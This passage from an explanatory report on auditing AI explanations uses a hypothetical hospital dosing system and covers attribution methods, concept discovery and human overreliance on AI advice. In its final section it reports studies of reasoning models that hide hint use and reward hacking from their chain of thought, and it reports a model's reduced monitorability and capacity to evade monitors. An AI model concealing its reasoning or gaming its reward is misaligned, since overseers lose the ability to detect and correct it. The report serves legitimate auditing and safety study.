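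The theorem doesn't make these attributions false. The system did recommend 5 mg less than it would have for the baseline patient, and Shapley values are a consistent way of dividing that difference. But Shapley values can't be relied on to show how the recommendation would change if the woman's kidneys got slightly worse. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly, which they found can outperform many complex attribution methods. Here, that means querying the model with kidney function values from 30 to 70, as in the consistency checks.

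### When explanations disagree

Rawal and colleagues compared SHAP with their own method, Rule of Thumb, on a model that estimated a 30-year-old's chance of diabetes at 23.5%. According to both methods, the person's glucose level lowered the estimate the most. But age raised the estimate according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

SHAP estimates how the output changes when the model receives this person's age instead of a typical one, while Rule of Thumb estimates how much someone predicting the output should revise their guess on learning the person's age. Suppose the hospital's system ignores age and uses only kidney function. Older patients tend to have weaker kidneys, so knowing a patient's age would still help somebody guess the dose. Rule of Thumb could therefore credit age even though the system never used it. That may be useful for predicting recommendations, but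 it doesn't faithfully explain how the system made them.

Rule of Thumb's main advantage is that it needs only a record of past inputs and outputs. Auditors who cannot query a company's system often train a *mimic model* to copy it and then explain the mimic. Rawal and colleagues argue that people can contest the result by choosing a different mimic. If age and kidney function usually go together, one mimic might rely on age and another on kidney function, and both might copy the system accurately for ordinary patients. Their attributions would differ, and testing them on ordinary patients would not show which attribution was correct for the real system.

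The same thing can happen when developers retrain a readable model. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing one input can change the graphs of other inputs correlated with it. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the four largest terms were counts of hospital stays over the patient's whole history and the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Because these counts overlap, another equally accurate model could divide the credit among them differently.

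When auditing an unexplained output, the auditor needs to know when the system's reasons differ from human ones. If explanation methods disagree, choosing the explanation that experts find most sensible could hide that difference, because it favours familiar reasons. Rawal and colleagues took a similar approach with a model that predicts court rulings, scoring each method by how closely the passages it highlighted matched those that people had marked as important. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62, while random highlighting scored 0.47.

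Some explanations may also be deliberately misleading. Adebayo and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues showing that people can manipulate saliency maps. An auditor should therefore be cautious about attributions that a vendor produced without supervision.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026), in *Sensemaking and AI*, ran three experiments on how people respond to AI suggestions they did not expect. In the first, 193 people solved four number puzzles. The early ones taught them to expect sequences that kept rising. The researchers then told half of them, regardless of their answer, that they had got the third puzzle wrong. On the fourth, about half saw a suggestion from an AI that was supposedly 70% accurate. It did not fit a rising sequence, although another pattern could justify it.

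About 29% of the 93 people who saw the suggestion accepted it, but only 3 of those who accepted it could explain it. Being told that they had failed the previous puzzle roughly tripled the odds of acceptance, although the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.1). The suggestion also slowed people down, from an average of 69 seconds to 110. The researchers excluded 39 others who chose not to look at it, so the results describe people who wanted advice.

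In the second experiment, 50 students thought aloud as they worked. Those who had been told they were wrong spent 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. Of the 11 students who accepted the suggestion, 7 spent all their remaining time trying to justify it. Some gave up on finding a reason and accepted it anyway.

In the third experiment, the researchers told all 163 participants that they had failed the previous puzzle. Without a suggestion, 89.7% then solved the last puzzle, compared with only 65% when the suggestion was one that no pattern could justify. IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary by di Prisco's business school, says blind reliance is even stronger when the output is clearly wrong, but the evidence for that is weaker. Blind acceptance was higher than with a suggestion that fitted the earlier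 puzzles, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062) and became significant only when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

These were number puzzles, and the participants didn't have to be experts. But experts may not be much safer. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi on medical advice that people believed came from an AI. Experts rated this advice as less reliable than advice from a human, but it influenced their decisions as much as it did those of novices. Some doctors reached the right diagnosis only when the advice was right.

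Explanations don't reliably fix this. Ghassemi also described a study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when they saw only its answers. A clear formula may make a model seem trustworthy without helping people notice when it is wrong.

The evidence that explanations can help is better for other tasks. Kenny and colleagues describe a study by Warren and colleagues that taught people to predict whether somebody's blood alcohol was over a limit. People who had seen counterfactual explanations were right on 63.6% of new cases, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for no explanation. In a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by changing its training data. They did best with a dashboard that combined SHAP-based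 explanations with information about the data, and worst with the explanations alone, though the differences were small. Neither study tested whether people could recognise a wrong recommendation.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Yampolskiy's chess program allows this, because people can check the moves that lead to checkmate. But the cardiologists can confirm that an attribution of −3 mg to kidney function is correct and still not know whether 5 mg is the right dose. The argument fits the evidence well, though an attribution can still suggest something to verify, such as how fast the woman's kidneys clear the drug.

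### When an attribution may count as evidence

An auditor could use this checklist before relying on an attribution:

1. **Define the question.** "Would the dose rise if her kidney function were 60?" is precise enough to answer. If the auditor can query the system directly, that answer takes priority over any attribution.
2. **Explain the real system.** If only a mimic is available, build several that copy the system equally well, and keep only the findings they share. Even shared findings are weaker evidence than a query to the system itself.
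3. **Vary the baseline.** Repeat the calculation with several realistic patients and report which ones. A finding that depends on one arbitrary baseline says little about the woman.
4. **Break the model.** Randomise the weights, or retrain a copy on shuffled outcomes, and compare the attributions numerically, including their signs. If they hardly change, find out whether the task explains it, as Yona and Greenfeld suggest, before using them.
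5. **Plant a known cause.** Train a copy whose dose depends on a fact the auditor has chosen, and see whether the method finds it. This catches methods that pass the previous test by producing noise.
6. **Try a second method.** If two methods disagree about whether a fact raised or lowered the dose, check what each one measures and settle the matter with queries.
7. **Test a prediction.** Change the facts that got the most credit, within medically possible limits, and see whether the dose changes as expected. Then change some that got none, alone and in combination.
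8. **Look for an outside reason.** Ask how the records came to contain the pattern, and whether past treatment could have produced it, as it did for asthma. Support for the dose itself has to come from evidence about patients.
9. **Protect the experts' judgement.** Finish the blind review before the cardiologists see any explanations. When they do see them, include some wrong recommendations with equally polished explanations, and measure how many they catch.

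## Drawing new knowledge out of a model and testing it

Even a correct attribution describes only the system. The woman's half dose is an insight only if it reflects something true of patients, such as that people with kidneys like hers live longer on less of the drug, and the hospital can test that without using the system. To get from a description of the system to a fact about patients, researchers have looked for what the system responds to in its inputs and searched its activations for the concepts it uses.

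### Telling men's eyes from women's

Neural networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, which eye specialists cannot do. The best of these networks, which Poplin and colleagues trained on about 1.8 million images, had an AUROC of 0.97. Saliency maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but a specialist who knows that the disc matters still doesn't know what to look for in it.

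Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, tried to find out. They had a warning from earlier work, which had compared about 40 measurements between men and women on a single set of images without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the 40 truly differed, about two would look significant at the usual 5% level. They therefore split their images into three sets and used each for a different purpose:

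1. **Train the network.** They used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, 3,146 from a public collection and 1,600 from a Vancouver hospital. About 70% were for training and the rest for tuning and testing, with all of one patient's images kept together.
2. **Collect ideas.** They examined what the network responded to and wrote down every difference between the sexes that it might be using.
3. **Shortlist.** They turned the ideas into 14 measurements and compared men and women on 100 new images, without correcting for multiple tests.
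4. **Confirm.** They tested the shortlisted measurements on 400 further images, this time with a correction.

On new images, the network's AUROC was 0.676 for the public collection and 0.785 for the hospital's. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, as expected.

The ideas came from saliency maps and *feature visualisation*. The saliency maps combined GradCAM with guided backpropagation, and Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps hardly change when the network's weights are made random. In feature visualisation, a program repeatedly alters a photograph to raise the network's confidence in a chosen answer. When that answer was "male", thick vessels and a dark ring around the optic disc appeared. Delavari and colleagues made these pictures with a simpler network than their best one because its pictures were easier to understand.

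These weaknesses matter less here because the pictures were only a source of ideas, and the evidence came from comparing real men and women. A misleading picture would most likely have wasted a measurement.

Nine measurements went on to the final test, although the published results list ten below the 5% threshold. Five of the nine passed. The table gives each *effect size*, the difference between the averages for men and women divided by the standard deviation.

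| Measurement | Effect size in 100 images | Effect size in 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
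| Radius of the vessel-free centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every effect shrank in the second sample, and the largest fell by about three-quarters. This is the same selection effect that inflates a system's top scores. Without the second sample, Delavari and colleagues would have reported that men's retinas have far more vessel branches than women's. At the first sample's effect size of 1.07, a randomly chosen man would have more branches than a randomly chosen woman about 78% of the time, compared with about 58% at the second sample's 0.27.

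The correction, *Benjamini-Hochberg*, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The results that survive it are also a little weaker than they look. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the smaller sample had already set the direction. But with two-sided tests, the same effect sizes would leave only three confirmed findings: the branches, the nodes and the darker ring. The 400 images also came from only 297 people, and two eyes from one person are not independent evidence.

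The five findings also don't explain all that the network can do. If they were independent, a program that combined them would have an AUROC of about 0.65. The real figure would be lower because the findings overlap, as a retina with more vessel branches usually has more nodes too. The network reached 0.785 on the hospital's images, but those came from much older patients, so the comparison is rough.

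Delavari and colleagues have not shown that the network uses these differences. They infer that it does because pictures made from the network suggested them, but a feature can differ between the sexes and appear in such a picture without having much influence on the network's answers. They could check by lightening the ring around the disc in a man's photograph and seeing whether the network becomes less confident that he is a man. They would need this test to show that they have explained the network faithfully, though not to support their finding about retinas.

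### Faces in court and pain in the knee

Some patterns are hard to measure with software, so people may have to name them first. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan addressed this in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), training a network to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would jail that person before trial. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions.

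To find out which aspects of a face mattered, the researchers generated pairs of realistic faces that looked similar but differed in the network's predicted likelihood of jail. They then asked ordinary people to describe the difference between the faces in each pair. The descriptions suggested that judges are less likely to jail people who look well groomed and people with full, heavy faces. Ratings of real mugshots supported both ideas, and neither race nor the facial qualities psychologists had already studied explained the pattern.

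This method has an advantage over the retinal one because people can notice a quality like grooming without a predefined measurement. But the network learned from judges' decisions, so the pattern it revealed is about judges and gives no reason to think that badly groomed defendants are more dangerous. An auditor who found the same pattern in a system that recommends bail would have learned that the system copies judges' habits.

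The choice of label matters just as much in a study of knee pain. X-ray signs of osteoarthritis match patients' pain poorly. *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) suggests that earlier analyses may have left out the features that best identify painful knees. Black patients also report more pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally bad. Their extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that radiologists' grades miss.

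Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, gives the design: 25,049 observations of 2,877 people for training, and 11,320 observations of another 1,295 people for validation. To measure the racial gap that remains after allowing for severity, they fitted an equation of this form:

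$$\text{pain} = a + b\cdot\text{group} + c\cdot\text{severity}$$

Here "group" is 1 for patients in the disadvantaged group and 0 for the rest, so $b$ is the difference in pain between the two groups at equal severity. They calculated $b$ once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction.

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. So at least some of what the grades leave unexplained seems to be visible in the X-ray.

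A network trained to reproduce radiologists' grades could not have shown this, because it would have learned to miss the same things they do. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as unusual because the researchers built an algorithm specifically to reduce a health disparity, while most work in the area looks for disparities that algorithms cause.

Like the pneumonia detectors, the network may have relied on signs of which clinic took the X-ray, or of the patient's race. An auditor would want to know whether the predictions still correlate with pain among patients of the same race at the same clinic. Even if they do, radiologists would have reason to suspect that their grading scale is incomplete, but couldn't learn from the network's score which feature to add.

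### Searching AlphaZero for ideas humans lack

Patterns in images usually have a location, which helps people name them, but a chess plan has none because it unfolds over many moves. Researchers have looked for such plans inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself and never saw a human game.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that simple calculations on the network's activations can recover many concepts that human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that humans don't have.

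The method represents each concept as a *concept vector*, a direction in AlphaZero's activations. This assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight line through the space of activations. Good evidence supports this assumption in many networks, but the method would miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated way.

The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where the final version and an earlier one chose different moves. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's review of the work, puts the difference at 75 rating points, so the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. Ideas that separate two such strong players are likely to be advanced.

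In each position, AlphaZero's search considers many continuations and prefers one. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred line with a rejected line, ignoring pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those could be arbitrary. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of the rejected one, they looked for a vector $v$ that solves

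$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The product $v \cdot z$ multiplies each activation by the matching entry of $v$ and adds the results to give the amount of the concept in a position. The condition requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. When AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and minimising it sets most entries to zero, so the concept involves as few activations as possible.

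A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must require the preferred line to score higher than the rejected line by some margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the layer has three activations. After one move, the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, −1). The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0). After the next move, the differences are (−2, 1, 1), and the first vector fails because it gives −1. The smallest vector that works for both moves is (0, 1, 0), which picks out the one activation that is higher in the preferred line both times. Schut and colleagues added further comparisons, with rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident.

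To choose which of AlphaZero's layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from its games through the network, did the same with grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. The activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions in two late layers, 19 and 23, so the researchers searched those layers. By the same count, the board positions were less varied in AlphaZero's games than in the grandmasters', so a greater variety of positions does not explain the difference.

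### Removing concepts that nobody could learn or that humans already have

Finding a vector is weak evidence that it represents an idea. A layer has thousands of activations, so some vector will nearly always satisfy a few dozen inequalities, even if the two lines of play differ in no way that a player would recognise. Schut and colleagues therefore put each vector through two filters.

The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps another network to play. For each vector, the researchers collected *prototypes*, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the concept's conditions. They took a less developed version of AlphaZero that did not yet play the right moves in these positions, trained it to copy AlphaZero's choices in some of them, and tested it on the others. If the vector stands for a real idea, practice on some prototypes should help with the rest. They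 compared this student's improvement with that of a student trained on random positions, to see how much any extra training would have helped.

The novelty filter asks whether the vector belongs more to AlphaZero's games than to human ones. Let $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ be the main directions in which the activations vary across AlphaZero's games, and $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ the main directions for grandmasters' games. The filter tries to rebuild $v$ from the first $k$ directions in each set and compares how much is left over:

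$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i h_i\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i a_i\Big\rVert^2$$

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games supply better material for the concept than human games do.

The first version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 1,000 candidate vectors would yield 17 or 18 concepts. An auditor who skipped the teachability filter and asked experts to interpret the unfiltered vectors would mostly be asking them to explain noise, and the number-puzzle experiments showed that some people will find a reason for almost anything.

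The novelty filter is less convincing, because it compares games, and human games don't include everything people know about chess. Grandmasters may know a plan but avoid it because it is too risky against the clock, and the filter would then count that plan as new.

One surviving concept appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened Black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and starts slowly transferring its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it. They also drew graphs relating the new concepts to ones people have already named. Lichess describes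 one new concept that was closely related to recapturing and to having more space.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each player first chose a move in each of a set of prototype positions and commented on it. The player then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which gave its main line and a few relevant alternatives. Finally, the player solved new positions based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no description of the concepts, so they had to work them out from the examples.

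All four did better on the final set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

These numbers come from very few puzzles. Each player saw between 36 and 48, so if half were in the final test, each puzzle counted for 4 to 6 percentage points. The smallest improvement could be one extra correct answer. With about 20 puzzles before teaching and 20 after, the score of a player whose ability had not changed would often differ by 15 points in either direction. Luck could easily explain a rise of 6 points but is unlikely to explain one of 42. If improvement and decline were equally likely for each player, all four would improve one time in 16.

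The grandmasters' scores could also have risen for reasons other than luck or learning a concept. The main text describes no comparison group of players who took both tests without teaching, and none who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. The student networks had a comparison of the second kind, but a comparison mattered more for the grandmasters because people can learn things from a test that a network cannot. After seeing the first solutions, a grandmaster might realise that the obvious move is usually wrong in these puzzles and start looking for odd ones, which would raise the score without any new understanding of chess. The final set may also have been easier.

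A Lichess blogger also suspects that the grandmasters missed some of AlphaZero's moves because they could not calculate as far ahead, not because they lacked the concept. In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn one square, and only then moves it to the good square. Several moves later, the pawn's position decides which side is better. Strong players already know that provoking a weakness can be useful.

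A larger study could separate these explanations by randomly assigning players to study the concept's positions, random AlphaZero positions or nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 65%, it would need about 170 answers per group, or at least eight or nine players per group solving 20 puzzles each. It would have to use weaker players, because there are few world champions. Schut and colleagues call their human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

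Even a perfect version of this study would show only that people can learn AlphaZero's concepts, not that the concepts are correct, because a wrong idea can also be taught if it is consistent. The study counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a grandmaster who learned to repeat one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored a point. It tested the student networks the same way.

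In chess, it is easy to check whether a teachable concept is also useful. A different strong program can play on many times from AlphaZero's move and from the grandmaster's original one, and the concept is useful if AlphaZero's moves score better. The hospital has no such program to check its system. If the system had learned to prevent dizzy spells in the first month with a dose that reduced survival, the same procedure could extract that idea, confirm that it was new to cardiology, and teach it to the cardiologists, whose scores would rise as they learned to prescribe the harmful dose.

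### An Alzheimer's signal from a model of DNA

The AlphaZero method needs a system that compares plans and rejects some of them. Many scientific models make a single prediction, so researchers who want to know what such a model has learned often use a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller network that learns to describe the model's activations $z$ as a combination of a few items from a long list of *features*:

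$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1), \qquad \hat z = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each entry of $f$ measures how strongly one feature is present. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat z$ as close as possible to $z$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. If a layer has 1,000 activations, the autoencoder might have 16,000 features and use only 30 of them for any one input. A single activation usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, but a feature that is active for only a few inputs often corresponds to something people can identify. The features are unlabelled, so someone has to work out what each one means from the inputs that activate it.

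Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* makes the most ambitious claim so far for this approach. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the insides of AI models, studied a model called Pleiades. The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, which has 7 billion weights, on human DNA, including the loose fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had also used Pleiades' activations to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. It trained the classifier on data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

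Goodfire began with probes, which showed that Pleiades' final layer contains information about a DNA fragment's length and its *methylation*, a pattern of chemical marks that affects which genes are active. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on methylation. Probes can't show whether the classifier uses the information they find, so Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

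This produced a claim that Goodfire could test without Pleiades, namely that the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood differ between people with and without Alzheimer's. Goodfire calculated seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. It kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that were selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and used them to fit a logistic regression. It then tested this simple model, and others built from signals known from earlier research, on 25 people from a separate group of patients.

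| Measurements in the simple model | AUROC on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length result held up on independent data in the sense that its interval excludes 0.5, the score expected from chance. This was a harder test than a random subset of the original data would have been, because the separate group differed in age, method of diagnosis and perhaps sample handling. When Goodfire applied its final model to people with Parkinson's disease, the AUROC was 0.51, so the signal does not seem to be a general sign of neurodegeneration.

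With only 25 people, the data fit a nearly useless test (0.56) about as well as an excellent one (0.95). Goodfire says fragment length generalises better than the signals reported earlier, but the intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap too much to be sure. Goodfire also tried six models on the same 25 people, so the highest of the six scores is probably somewhat inflated.

Goodfire acknowledges most of this. It calls the work an early proof of concept, says that validation in larger groups is under way, and warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected. For example, if one clinic had stored patients' blood longer than controls' blood, the fragments might have broken down differently. However, the company's *Life Sciences* page presents the result as the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large model of this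 kind. Until results from the larger studies are available, it would be more accurate to call it a promising candidate.

Goodfire's more modest claim is that examining a model helps researchers decide what to test first. Biologists could already measure fragment length, and cancer researchers do, but they had no reason to try it for Alzheimer's before thousands of other possibilities. On this view, the model is useful if hypotheses drawn from it prove correct more often than researchers' own guesses, even if some are wrong. One success isn't enough to show whether they do, and a fair count would include the features that led nowhere.

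The case was also unusually easy to interpret because the features matched a quantity that biologists already knew how to measure. A feature that matched no existing measurement might be a greater discovery, but it would have been much harder to turn into 2,478 numbers and a logistic regression using Goodfire's method. The same page advertises a database of predictions for 4.2 million human genetic variants, with readable explanations. Those predictions are also candidates, and even with a readable explanation, someone still has to check whether a particular variant causes disease.

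### Turning what a model has learned into an equation

In physics and engineering, researchers can sometimes replace a network with a formula. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe several ways to find the simplest equation that adequately describes the data or the function a network has learned.

One method, *sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, starts with a library of terms that might appear in the equation. For a swinging pendulum at angle $\theta$, the library could contain $\theta$, $\theta^2$, $\sin\theta$, the speed $\dot\theta$ and so on. The method then looks for the acceleration as a weighted sum of these terms with as many weights as possible equal to zero. Given good measurements of a pendulum without friction, it should find

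$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity and $L$ the length of the pendulum. If the only data are a video, an autoencoder can first compress each frame into two numbers that play the role of angle and speed, and the search for an equation can use those.

A short equation is easier to test than a network, because it makes definite predictions about conditions nobody has tried. Somebody who has only seen a one-metre pendulum can build a four-metre one and check whether small swings take twice as long. Vinuesa and colleagues say that this approach has produced new, readable models of turbulence, plasmas and other systems. They would accept some loss of accuracy for simplicity. One of their examples is Galileo's account of falling objects, which gives everything the same acceleration. It is wrong about a feather because it leaves out air resistance, but it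 captured the underlying principle.

That trade suits science better than it suits auditing. A physicist wants the general law and can add air resistance later, but an auditor needs to know why the system departed from the usual answer in one case, and the simplification may have removed the part that explains it. If a short formula reproduces the hospital system's output for 99% of patients but gives the 70-year-old woman a full dose, it doesn't explain her half dose. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and that researchers need to validate them as rigorously as any other scientific claim.

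### From a strange dose to a claim about patients

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on the hospital's dosing system has a feature that is strongly active for the woman and for 300 other patients who were recommended unusually low doses. Looking through their records, a cardiologist notices that most of them had a potassium level that rose between their last two blood tests, although both results were in the normal range. Nobody on the ward had treated such a rise as a reason to lower the dose. The hospital could turn this into a test as follows:

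1. **Check that the feature affects the dose.** Set it to zero inside the network and see whether the woman's recommendation returns to 10 mg. Then change the potassium results in her record so that they no longer rise. If only the first change matters, the cardiologist has probably misread the feature.
2. **Try the feature on new patients.** Pick another 100 for whom it is active and 100 for whom it is not, and have someone who doesn't know which are which look for rising potassium. The original 300 patients can't confirm an idea that came from them.
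3. **State the claim without mentioning the system.** For instance: "Among patients whose potassium has risen by at least 0.5 units, those who take the full dose are more likely to die within two years than those who take half." The claim should name the outcome, the direction and the smallest difference that would matter.
4. **Keep a set of patients for the final test.** Use one set to settle details, such as whether the limit should be 0.4 or 0.6, and another to test the result once. Patients from a different hospital would be better still. Count every version of the claim that somebody tried, and correct for the number.
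5. **Measure the true objective.** Compare two-year survival as well as returns to hospital within 30 days, because only better survival would point to an insight.

Past records can make the claim more or less likely, but doctors had reasons for the doses they chose. If they gave half doses mainly to frail patients, the half dose could look harmful even if it is not, just as asthma looked protective because of the care it prompted. The hospital would need a trial, or a careful substitute for one, before teaching the rule to anyone.

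## Checking the model's stated reasons and looking for hidden objectives

Suppose the hospital had built its dosing system on a language model. The cardiologists could ask it why it halved the 70-year-old woman's dose, and it might answer that her kidneys clear the drug slowly. That answer would read the same whether it was a faithful explanation or a rationalisation. The system might also have learned an objective that its developers never intended, and its answer might leave that out. An auditor can test a stated reason with a fairly simple experiment, but finding an objective that the model doesn't reveal is much harder.

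### Testing whether a stated reason is faithful

Many current language models are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read these steps to see how a model reached its answer, often using a second model as a monitor. But the model can also carry out calculations that never appear in the written steps.

To test a stated reason, the auditor changes a suspected cause and watches both the answer and the reason. If the auditor suspects that the system copies earlier prescriptions, the test could go like this:

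1. Submit the woman's record 100 times as it stands, and 100 times with a note that a previous doctor halved her dose.
2. Count the half doses in each set.
3. Read the reasons given for the half doses in the second set, and count how many mention the note.
4. Change the fact that the system gave as its reason. If it cited her kidney function, raise that to a healthy level and see whether the dose goes up.

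Suppose the system recommends the half dose 10 times without the note and 60 times with it. The note then accounts for about 50 of those 60 recommendations. If only 15 of the 60 stated reasons mention the note, at least 35 of the recommendations it caused came with a reason that omitted it. The fourth step is necessary because a reason can omit one cause and still be right about another. The test covers only causes that somebody thought to test.

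Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test like this on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Another of their experiments is closer to the hospital's problem. They trained models with flawed scores that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned doing so in their chain of thought less than 2% of the time. So a chain of thought can show no sign of exploitation even when a model exploits its score on almost every prompt.

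OpenAI has since reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor than earlier ones. In the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought. Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decrease means that when Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information.

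OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, though a model that violates restrictions less often can still be harder to catch when it does.

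The trend may continue. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* describes safety experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing any text. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

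A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence when monitorability is lower. Suppose the half dose is equally likely to come from an insight or from proxy exploitation, and that the chain never wrongly suggests exploitation. If the chain reveals exploitation 80% of the time when it occurs, a clean chain lowers the probability of exploitation from 50% to 17%. If it reveals exploitation only 25% of the time, the probability falls to 43%.

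### Training a model to give answers that others can check

Another approach is to train models so that a weaker reader can check their answers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the *prover*, alongside a much smaller *verifier*:

1. The verifier learns from solutions marked right or wrong to estimate whether a solution is correct.
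2. In its helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. In its sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
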